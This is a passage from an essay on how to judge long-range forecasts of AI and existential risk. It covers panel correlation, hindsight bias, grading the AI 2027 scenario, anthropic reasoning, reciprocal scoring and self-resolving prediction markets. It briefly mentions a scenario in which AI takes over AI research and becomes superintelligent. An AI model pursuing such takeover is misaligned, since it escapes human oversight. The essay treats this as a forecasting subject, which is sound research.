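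The same thing happens when judges estimate a quantity, such as the size of a past risk, and the organizers average their answers. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, then *n* judges are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67 independent judges. Expanding the panel to twenty, as the Council hoped to do, raises that to 1.90, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2.

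Nobody has measured this correlation for experts who judge questions of AI risk, and it would be hard to measure without known answers. It may be high, because AI researchers read the same papers and a panel may work from a single briefing. The Council recruited from different organizations and fields to reduce it, but that may not be enough. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. This suggests that a mix of professions does not guarantee independent judgment, although similar forecasts do not prove shared mistakes.

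Organizers can do more by having judges write down their verdicts before they talk to each other, or by giving them different evidence to examine, than by adding judges. If this lowered the correlation between judges from 0.5 to 0.2, five judges would be worth 2.8 independent ones, which is more than any number of judges would be worth at 0.5.

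## Judging past risks in hindsight

The main reason to wait for a verdict is that later judges may have evidence that today's judges lack. In October 1962, American officials considering an invasion of Cuba did not know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons. A Soviet general disclosed this at a conference in Havana in 1992, and historians who had thought an invasion would stay conventional had to reconsider. A judge of AI risk in 2040 may similarly have a company's internal test results. Researchers with better methods could also re-examine a stored copy of an old model.

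Later judges still cannot observe what would have happened under a different decision, such as what criminals would have done with a model that a company withheld. They may find that a rival released a similar model, but then they have to decide how similar the two models were.

Judges also need to know how much of their hindsight to use. Suppose experts in 2025 put that year's risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. In 2040, people learn from newly released logs that a monitoring system the experts relied on was switched off for months. Had the experts known this, they would have said 4%. A judge who uses everything known in 2040, including the fact that no catastrophe happened, has to say 0%. The 1% figure is the right one for assessing the experts' reasoning, and the 4% figure is a better guide to how dangerous the year was. A judge can reach the 4% figure only by using the later evidence about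 the danger and ignoring the outcome.

### Letting posterity decide

In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes judging which scholars deserve prestige through markets in assets that pay according to how distant historians eventually rate them. Universities could then consult current prices when they hire. Hanson accepts that the historians would know our world less well than we do, but they would know which lines of research had proved fruitful. He would ask them to rank scholars against each other, and to judge how influential each should have been if others had listened more fairly. The historians could not observe that influence either, because it is counterfactual.

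Compound interest would pay for the historians' time. At a 7% real return, one dollar becomes a million in 204 years, though at 3% it becomes only about $416. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, Hanson suggests that neglected authors might pay to have posterity evaluate their work. A dollar invested at 6% grows to $339 in a century. If a dollar is invested for each work and historians evaluate a random 1% of the works, they have $33,900 to spend on each one they examine. Few people trading on these evaluations would live to collect, so most would have to profit by selling to later traders.

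Hanson suggests first having several teams of historians independently rank works from a few centuries ago, then comparing the rankings. This would be a useful test for any verdict question about the past, because teams that disagree cannot all be right. A project summary from the Foresight Institute estimates that the expert analysis would cost about $5 million, for six professors over six years, and describes the scheme as "more worth trying than known to work".

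In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill apply a similar idea to legislators. They imagine a legislative house that represents future generations and whose members receive "backwards pensions". These pensions would be set decades after the members leave office, according to the long-term effects of their decisions. Those effects could be judged against measurable targets or by the house then in power.

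John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* develops the second option for an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. Each assembly sets the pension bonuses of the assembly that served about 30 years earlier, and a later assembly will judge how well it did this. Members who want a good pension should therefore reward the policies that their own judges will approve of, and those judges have the same reason to consider the assembly that will judge them.

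If everyone knows which assembly is the last, the chain depends on that assembly's sense of justice, since nobody will reward it for judging well. If nobody knows, each assembly has a financial reason to cooperate, provided that

*γ* < 1 − *δ*.

Here *γ* is the value an auditor places on giving her predecessors a dollar, and *δ* is the discount she applies to her own future bonus, which includes the chance that she will die or that the government will abolish the scheme. If *δ* is 0.7, a promised dollar is worth 30 cents to her, so she must value giving her predecessors a dollar at less than 30 cents. Otherwise she would rather be generous than strict, and later auditors would stay honest only if the bonuses kept growing.

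The condition makes honest auditing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each assembly could instead pay its predecessors regardless of what they did, and expect its successors to do the same. John thinks this is unlikely, partly because people at the time would repeal a corrupt scheme. But they could do that only if they could tell good long-term policy from bad, which is the judgment the auditors were meant to provide. Nobody has tried the scheme, and John expects it to extend political horizons to centuries at most.

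John also asks whether auditors should judge decisions by how the world turned out or by what the assembly could have known. He thinks the first standard is easier for the auditors and the second is easier for the people they judge, and he endorses neither without qualification. The choice matters a great deal for a regulator of rare catastrophes, because thirty years without a catastrophe could result from either good regulation or luck, and auditors who look only at outcomes would pay the same pension in both cases.

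### Grading old forecasts

Forecasts with some target dates already past are useful for seeing how much discretion graders have, because most of the relevant facts are available.

During quiet periods, a person who always expects nothing to happen looks like a good judge of risk. The first results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely separated the participants and did not show whose long-run estimates to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. One reason was that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen.

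The research group Epoch AI and two other organizations reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 forecasters. Most of the forecasters expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2040. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on a test of difficult mathematics (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but too low on cybersecurity tasks (62%, against 82%). They also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

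Even these questions required some judgment to resolve. The result for one benchmark of AI research tasks came from five of its seven tasks, and stronger models that nobody had tested might have scored higher. The reviewers raised the result on a computer-use benchmark from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers, so the company was in effect the judge. It raised three, including the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, an increase the median forecaster had given a 30% chance. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

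Grading a whole scenario leaves more room for choice. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the scenario's creators, concluded that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred 65% because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought should not dominate the grade. Their argument is reasonable, but the choice of method changes the grade by up to 19 percentage points.

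The graders also had to decide what had been predicted about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of their 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. Later evidence changed another grade. The scenario had assumed that AI tools were speeding up research by a certain amount in early 2025. A METR experiment then found that programmers worked more slowly with such tools, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. Its revised estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start.

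Graders also have to choose how to score partly correct forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as zero and 57% if they count as half. One remedy is to state in advance what evidence would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of a well-known essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, does this for each of its verdicts.

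The *AI 2027* and State of AI graders scored their own work, which gave them a reason to be lenient. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two familiar defenses of a failed prediction, that the event almost happened and that it will still happen later. Both can be true, and a judge of past risk has to take "it almost happened" seriously. Neither the *AI 2027* grading nor the review of the 2025 survey measured how often independent graders would reach the same verdict, so it is unclear how much the grades depend on who assigned them.

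### Judges who know how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more likely after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read an account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and use it to judge how likely each of four possible endings had been. Readers who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Readers who weren't told the ending gave a Gurkha victory about 21%, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it about 38%. The bias persisted in a follow-up in which Fischhoff asked readers to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

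Questions about how dangerous a past year was will mostly concern years without a catastrophe, because a catastrophe makes the danger obvious. Hindsight bias will therefore mostly push verdicts toward "safe". This bias lowers the judge's hit rate, and a majority vote will not remove it because it affects all panel members in the same direction.

Outcome bias is a related tendency to rate a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of it in 1988. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, although they knew the physician had the same information in both versions. When asked, the students said that outcomes should not count. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with 692 and found the same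 bias. In Baron and Hershey's gambling cases, students also rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly. Showing judges how the rejected option would have turned out, even where possible, would therefore not make their assessment of a decision fair.

Judgments of counterfactuals can also depend on how finely the possible outcomes are divided, as Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow showed in 2001 with experts on world politics. They asked how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been, at successive points, to end peacefully, and how likely it had been to end more violently. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. But when experts first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean or fighting that spread, they gave those endings more probability in total, and the sum exceeded 100%. For example, an expert might give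 20% to any violent ending, but then 15% to local fighting and 12% to wider fighting. Experts with a strong preference for neat explanations also tended to dismiss near misses that contradicted their theories.

Organizers can therefore raise the judges' estimate of past danger by listing the ways disaster could have happened, or lower it by asking one general question. They should fix the form of the question before forecasting starts, and check that the judges' answers are consistent with each other.

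Another remedy is to use a judge that does not know the outcome. People cannot forget a famous event, but developers can leave recent data out of a language model's training. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* describes a test in which models forecast events from late 2025 that were already over. Models trained only on earlier data could take part, but the researchers excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because its training data ran to January 2026 and it had picked up information about the outcomes. A model used to judge past risk in this way would also lack the later documents that were the reason to wait before judging. The organizers would have to supply these, and a document written in 2040 would probably reveal that the world survived 2025.

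### When prevention works

The best-known dispute about successful prevention concerns the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent more than $300 billion, by common estimates, on finding and repairing them. Few serious failures occurred in January 2000. Some people credited the repairs, while others concluded that the danger had been a myth.

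The lack of a disaster that January was very weak evidence about whether the danger had been real or imaginary. Suppose a judge thought the two equally likely, and gave the repairs a 95% chance of success if the danger was real. Seeing no disaster would lower the judge's probability of a real danger only from 50% to 48.7%.

Comparisons between countries are more informative, though not decisive. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States or Britain and had little trouble, which suggests that some of the American and British spending was unnecessary. But a country that depended less on old custom-built software had less to repair, and one that bought foreign software benefited from repairs that others had paid for. The errors that were missed are evidence that repairs were needed. In Sheffield, England, a date error led a hospital computer to miscalculate the ages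 of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a child with Down syndrome.

Engineers could test whether an individual program needed its Y2K repair by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing whether an unrepaired copy failed, but they could not test whether thousands of failures together would have disrupted a whole economy. Researchers can similarly remove a safeguard from a withheld AI model and find out, in isolation, whether the model would help someone plan an attack on a hospital. That result would help a judge, who would still have to estimate whether criminals would have attempted the attack and whether the hospital's defenses would have held.

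### Counterfactuals in simulated worlds

A computer simulation is the one setting where researchers can observe what would have happened if one thing had been different, because they can return to an earlier moment, change that thing and run the simulation again. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, used simulations this way in a program called Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS), launched in 2017. Intelligence agencies review their failures and conclude that a different method would have prevented them, but IARPA noted that there was little evidence that such lessons are usually right.

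Hundreds of people took part in FOCUS, according to IARPA's program summary. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams. Participants studied what had happened in a simulated world and estimated what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. The organizers could score these estimates against the simulation, which makes FOCUS the closest thing to a direct test of retrospective judges.

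*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one experiment from the program. After several hours of training, groups of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and a model of city traffic. Participants drew up a causal model, made a first forecast, discussed it with their team and revised it. The researchers then compared ways of combining the team members' answers. The best method, averaging each person's first and final forecasts, reduced the error score by only 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Weighting members by their performance in training or their own confidence made almost no difference, and weighting them by their teammates' confidence in them made the result slightly worse. If this holds elsewhere, reputation among colleagues is a poor way to choose judges of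 counterfactuals.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a similar test for AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete. They copied a saved game, gave one civilization 500 extra gold or a different form of government, and let the game continue. They also gave ten people ordinary forecasting questions about the game, and their combined answers scored about the same as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Ten people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result suggests that reading a report about an unfamiliar world is not enough to judge it well.

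A later version ran each saved world 1,000 times with different random events. This gives a close estimate of an event's true probability, which a judge of past risk lacks. A forecaster who said 20% when the event occurred in only 20 of the 1,000 runs was wrong, even if the event did not occur in the run that everyone watched.

The expanded *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI models in this way. For rare events in a simulated city, such as certain disasters, the average true probability was 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation is expected because the researchers selected questions with low true probabilities, which leave an imprecise forecaster more room to err upward. The more capable models overestimated less. The models had little or no time for step-by-step reasoning, so these results may understate what they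 can do.

In the strategy game, the researchers told the models one true fact about what happened later and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered appreciably, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. Similarly, a judge who receives a newly released document may know that it makes a past year look more dangerous without knowing by how much.

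The models did better on an intervention with a well-understood effect. In a simulated epidemic, all 23 models in the comparison predicted infections under a vaccination program more accurately than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations at predicting the disease's course without vaccination. The equations worked because epidemiologists know roughly how infections spread. Nobody has comparable equations for how criminals or governments would respond to a new AI model, so these tests cannot show that a judge is right about AI, though they can show which judges are bad at counterfactuals in general. Karger and colleagues proposed using simulated worlds to train people to estimate probabilities below 1%.

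### Survivors as judges

Only survivors can judge a past extinction risk, and philosophers disagree about what they may infer from having survived. Suppose the risk of extinction over some period was either 20% or 2%, with each equally likely beforehand, and humanity survives the period.

The ordinary way to update is to imagine 1,000 such periods, 500 at each level of risk. Humanity survives 400 of the high-risk periods and 490 of the low-risk ones. Of the 890 periods it survives, 400 are high-risk, so the probability of high risk falls from 50% to about 45%. On another view, survivors were bound to find that they had survived whether the risk was high or low, so the observation is no evidence about the risk and the probability stays at 50%.

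The second view draws support from the "anthropic shadow", which Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in 2010. Let *P* be the probability of a catastrophe in some period and *Q* the probability that it would leave no observers. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

If *P* is 10% and *Q* is 90%, this comes to 1.1%. Survivors who took the frequency of catastrophes in their own past as the true rate would underestimate the danger by a factor of about nine. The effect is strongest for the deadliest events, because they remove the most observers.

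Critics accept the formula but reject the conclusion that survivors should raise their estimates to account for the missing histories. They argue that survival is itself evidence, and that the shadow appears only if the judge leaves out the probability of surviving. That probability is 1 − *PQ*. Given survival, the probability that no catastrophe occurred is (1 − *P*) / (1 − *PQ*). Multiplying the two gives 1 − *P*, the ordinary probability of a period without a catastrophe, which does not depend on *Q*.

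Two essays from 2023 defend this position. Christopher King argued that the shadow makes people act against their own earlier plans. Before the period begins, someone could bet on the level of risk, with the bet counting only if humanity survives. The fair odds are 45%. If she insists on 50% afterward, she has changed her mind although nothing unexpected has happened. Jessica Taylor argued that the shadow fails under both leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence.

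A defender can reply that nobody could have observed the other outcome. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example is a strong answer. A prisoner who survives because fifty marksmen all missed could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. This answer is especially persuasive for AI risk in recent years, because most of the judges will have been alive beforehand and could have written down their expectations. It is less clear for the distant past, where a catastrophe might have prevented observers from evolving at all.

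The choice between 45% and 50% hardly matters for one period, but the gap grows with each safe period. After 20 safe periods in a row at the same unknown level of risk, ordinary updating reduces the probability of the high risk to 1.7%, while the view that survival isn't evidence leaves it at 50%. Organizers who ask how dangerous several decades were should therefore tell judges whether to count survival as evidence.

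Evidence about near misses can make the dispute over whether to update on survival less important. Suppose that 60% of the high-risk periods that humanity survives leave evidence of a near miss, compared with 10% of the low-risk ones. If judges find such evidence, those who update on survival put the probability of the high risk at 83%, and those who ignore survival put it at 86%. If a thorough search finds nothing, the figures are 27% and 31%. In both cases, the result of the search changes the estimate far more than the choice of whether to update on survival.

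## Paying forecasters for agreeing with later forecasters

With expert panels and retrospective judges, forecasters must wait for a verdict, sometimes for decades. Organizers can avoid the wait through intersubjective resolution, which uses other forecasters as the judge. They might pay members of one group for accurately predicting a second group's forecasts, or pay all forecasters according to how closely they match the last forecast. Payment can arrive within weeks, even if the question is about the year 2100. This also removes the incentive to report a zero chance of human extinction, because forecasters no longer have to survive until the question's deadline to be paid.

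The drawback is circularity. If the answer is whatever other forecasters say, any answer becomes correct once everybody gives it.

### Any shared answer can sustain itself

The worry about paying forecasters for agreement is that they will try to guess what other forecasters will say, and that their forecasts will stop reflecting the facts. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the winner is the reader whose choices come closest to the average. To win, a reader should ignore her own taste and guess what the others will choose, knowing that they are guessing too. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) quotes Keynes's description of people "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

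*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If Bob and Charlie answer 0, Anna can win only by answering 0 too, even if she has done the modeling and believes the figure is 500 million. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million, so each of the three shared answers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. An equilibrium is uninformative if everyone gives the same answer whatever they know.

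The outcome changes if the forecasters know that one of them is diligent. If Anna always does the modeling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does (they don't need to know who), then every answer except 500 million is sure to lose. Bob and Charlie will then do the modeling too, if the prize is worth the effort.

Forecasters do need to be fairly confident that someone else has done the modeling. Suppose Anna and Bob are the only forecasters, the prize is $100, and the modeling would take $20 worth of Bob's time. Bob thinks Anna has done the modeling with probability *x*, and that otherwise she will answer 100 million. Modeling earns him $100*x* − $20 on average, and answering 100 million after a quick search earns him $100(1 − *x*). He should do the modeling only if *x* is above 60%.

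The example also assumes that careful people reach the same answer, which is not true of AI risk. The skeptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were still far apart after eight weeks of work. A forecaster who knew that the others were diligent still would not know which camp's answer to expect, because that would depend on who was in the reference group. If the two camps' forecasts did not overlap, the median of a group of twelve skeptics and eleven concerned experts would be a skeptic's forecast. Replacing one skeptic with a concerned expert would move the median to the other camp.

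### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organizers recruit forecasters with excellent records, divide them into separate teams, and pay each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median. She can't see the other team's work, but she knows that its members are good at forecasting and want to be accurate, so her best guess at their answer should be her best guess at the truth. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging which measures would reduce a risk the most.

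The method depends heavily on the quality of the reference group. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that good forecasters will correctly predict bad forecasters' poor answers, so a tournament with many bad forecasters will converge on a poor answer. He jokes that Philip Tetlock's books served to create common knowledge of how good superforecasters are.

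A forecaster may also know something that the other team does not. Lehmann's example is a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write only "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The inventors of reciprocal scoring reply that a large team is unlikely to miss anything important. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But for the teams of twelve they actually used, the chance is 28%, and whoever finds the article must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

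Shared information is a less obvious problem. In a mathematical model by Karger and colleagues, honesty is the best policy for forecasters who care partly about the truth and partly about matching the average forecast. But each forecaster in the model has only her own independent evidence, and the result changes if there is also a source that everyone has read.

Suppose a famous report predicts 100 million pandemic deaths, a forecaster's own research points to 500 million, and she considers the two equally reliable. Her honest estimate is 300 million. The other forecasters have read the report but not her research, so she expects their average to be closer to 100 million. If everyone cares equally about truth and agreement and reasons this way, her best answer is about 233 million. If agreement matters nine times as much as truth, it is about 136 million. If only agreement matters, she should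 repeat the 100 million and ignore her own research. A well-known estimate of AI risk could pull forecasts toward it in the same way.

Two simpler problems are laziness and cheating. A forecaster can agree on a number with a friend on the other team and skip the research. The inventors suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and asking outside judges to grade the forecasters' explanations.

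### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. They promised one group $100 prizes for the best Brier scores, and a second group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told the third group, the control, that they would pick its prizewinners at random. The panel's 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for their own accuracy prizes.

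The table shows each group's median error, standardized so that zero is the control group's average. More negative numbers are better. (The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters worsened its average.)

| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
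| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal and Brier scoring performed about equally well on the central forecast (p = 0.40), and both clearly outperformed the unscored control group. On the second measure, which also counted participants' high and low estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03), with about two-thirds of Brier scoring's advantage over the control group. The two scored groups spent similar amounts of time on the task and consulted similar numbers of sources.

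This is good evidence that people will work for a reward based on someone else's forecast. But as Lehmann objects, it did not test the circular part of the idea. The researchers scored the superforecasters against what happened, so the reference group had an ordinary reason to be accurate. The participants could also assume that superforecasters would be more accurate than themselves. In a real application, two similar groups would predict each other, and neither would be scored against the facts.

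The participants also don't seem to have thought much about the superforecasters. The reciprocal group, whose prize depended on matching the superforecasters, gave nearly the same answers as the Brier group, whose prize depended on the outcome. For new daily COVID-19 cases in India, the median forecast was about 122,000 in the reciprocal group and 118,000 in the Brier group, but only 75,000 among the superforecasters. For the number of earthquakes on June 30, the three medians were 133, 130 and 180. The reciprocal group probably just forecast the event, as tournament organizers would want, but professional forecasters with more money at stake may study the reference group more carefully.

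The second study used reciprocal scoring for its intended purpose, forecasting counterfactual effects that nobody could observe. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many American lives each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies would save if the government introduced it immediately. The teams could not communicate, but they ranked the options in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to have the largest effect, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

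Similar rankings can still be wrong. Alexander notes that forecasters could agree with each other, and even with later research, because they had all copied the results of the same leading paper. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. They found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies, but the tournament's version was stricter than most real orders.

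The same forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked. Their median for 2020 was about 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. An ordinary tournament might have done no better in the summer of 2020. But if total deaths had been unobservable, as the effects of the policies were, comparing the two teams could not have revealed the error.

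In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Those seven seem to have responded to the incentive to match.

### When false agreement pays more

In peer prediction, an older approach, the organizer sets payments so that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each person expects to earn the most by being honest if everyone else is. This is possible because one person's experience is evidence about another's. For example, a reviewer who finds a paper excellent has some reason to expect that the next reviewer will like it too.

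Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with an online game about Halloween. A house gives out two kinds of candy, in proportions that depend on the type of house. Each player privately receives one piece and reports which kind it was. Under one payment rule, two players get $1.50 each if they both report the first kind, $1.20 each if they both report the second, and 10 or 30 cents if their reports differ. If the others are honest, a player earns more on average by reporting the first kind whenever she thinks another player is more than 48% likely to have received it. Her own candy helps her estimate that likelihood.

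Honest players earn an average of 91 cents under this rule. Players who all report the first kind every time earn $1.50, and the clown learns nothing about the candy. The researchers let small groups play for 20 or 30 rounds without talking to one another. When false agreement paid more than honesty, most players ended up coordinating on it. When other payment rules made simple false agreement unprofitable or unstable, players stopped using it but still did not become honest. Yet when the researchers paid people without peer prediction, most told the truth throughout.

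The game was a hard test of peer prediction because repeated play gave people many chances to learn to coordinate, and because honesty took no effort. A player only had to look at her candy, while a forecaster may need weeks of research, which a flat fee gives her no reason to do. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) reports a more favorable result from an online platform for predicting public events, where peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets.

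In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that a safeguard prevented a disaster, while the experts had typically predicted that only 20% would. Each yes answer then scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41 points, and each no answer scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. Experts also score higher for predicting the shares accurately.

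The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the safeguard worked will usually expect more yes answers than someone who thinks it failed. She should therefore expect yes to be more common than the group predicts, which makes yes the better answer for her. This reasoning requires a large group whose members started from the same beliefs. The method also has equilibria in which dishonest answers pay at least as well as honest ones.

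Most experiments have not really tested the formula, so we can't easily say how well it works. Researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximize their reward, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works rather well. In one experiment, people who had to make the donations they promised gave 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% if the researchers had told them that honest answers paid best. That statement alone could have produced the effect, whatever formula the researchers used. The statement may also be false, since honesty maximizes the reward only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold.

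A study of long-term energy prices used Bayesian truth serum to score experts' forecasts of the oil price in Australia, and its results show what can happen when the method's assumptions do not hold. Experts who predicted a rise of 11% to 25% received a high score, and so did those who predicted a rise of more than 50%. Those who predicted something in between received a negative score, even though no actual price could make their forecast less accurate than both of the others.

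### A market that resolves itself

People who come later and know more can also judge forecasters. Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of markets on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders in 2095 would bet on the actual answer, traders in 2090 on the 2095 market's price, traders in 2085 on the 2090 market's price, and so on back to the present. Nobody would have to wait more than five years for payment. Errors could accumulate, though. If each of 15 markets were biased by one percentage point in the same direction, today's price would move by about 15 points. The chain also requires a question that some event will eventually answer, because otherwise traders in the last market would have nothing to bet on.

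Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no fact at the end. It works as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds whatever she knows herself, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
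3. The final participant's report serves as the answer.
4. The last *k* participants receive a flat fee. Everyone before them is paid for improving on the previous report, as measured against the final one.

If *q*₀ is the previous report, *q* is the participant's own report and *c* is the closing report, her payment is

*c* · ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *c*) · ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)).

The payment is the difference between two cross-entropy scores, which measure how well one probability matches another. Say a participant raises the forecast from 20% to 30%. If the market closes at 40%, she earns 0.4 × ln(1.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.875) = 0.08 units. If it closes at 15%, she loses 0.05. Her expected payment is highest if she reports the value she expects the market to close at. If everyone is honest, that value is her own belief, because she has no reason to expect later evidence to push the forecast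 up rather than down.

The market would not work if it paid each participant according to the very next report, because participants would have an incentive to mislead the next person. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a participant's evidence will lead her to a probability of either 49% or 99%, and the person after her knows almost nothing. Suppose her evidence points to 49%. If she says so, the next person stays close to 49%, and her cross-entropy score is −0.693. If she falsely reports 99%, the next person believes her and also reports about 99%, and her score rises to −0.055 because confident agreement scores better than uncertain agreement.

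The solution is to have enough participants with independent evidence forecast after her and before the person who judges her. If there are dozens of them, their evidence will outweigh her false report, and the closing forecast will be close to what it would have been without that report.

The researchers prove a limit on how far she can expect to mislead. Let Δ be the difference between her own belief and what she expects the final participant to believe, given the report she makes. Then

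|Δ| ≤ ¼ · ((1 − *η*) / *η* − *η* / (1 − *η*)) · (1 − *δ*)^*k*.

Here *k* is the number of independent pieces of evidence, or signals, that the final participant has and she does not. The symbol *η* is the smallest probability that any signal can have, whether the true answer is yes or no. This lower bound rules out evidence strong enough to settle the question alone. If *η* is 0.1, no signal can be more than nine times as likely under one answer as under the other.

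*δ* describes how informative the weakest participant's evidence is. Each signal a participant might receive is assigned a number, which is the square root of the product of its probability if the answer is yes and its probability if the answer is no. These numbers add up to 1 if the evidence is worthless and to less if it is useful. Every participant's sum must be at most 1 − *δ*. A *δ* of 0.1 corresponds to a yes-or-no clue that is right about 72% of the time.

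With *η* and *δ* both at 0.1, the first part of the bound is 2.22, and each additional signal multiplies the bound by 0.9. Keeping |Δ| below 0.01, or one percentage point, takes 52 later signals. If the organizers want to score about 100 participants before those last 52, they should close the market with probability 1/152 after each report. Any given participant then has a 29% chance of being among the last 52, who receive only the flat fee.

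One percentage point is a large error for a rare catastrophe, but reducing the limit to a hundredth of a point raises the number of signals only from 52 to 95. Weak evidence raises the number much more. If the weakest participant's clue is right only 60% of the time and *η* stays at 0.1, keeping the error below one point takes 265 signals. These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, and a real market might need fewer. To make honesty strictly the best choice, the organizers must also consider how much a participant's possible signals differ, since similar signals are easier to pass off as one another.

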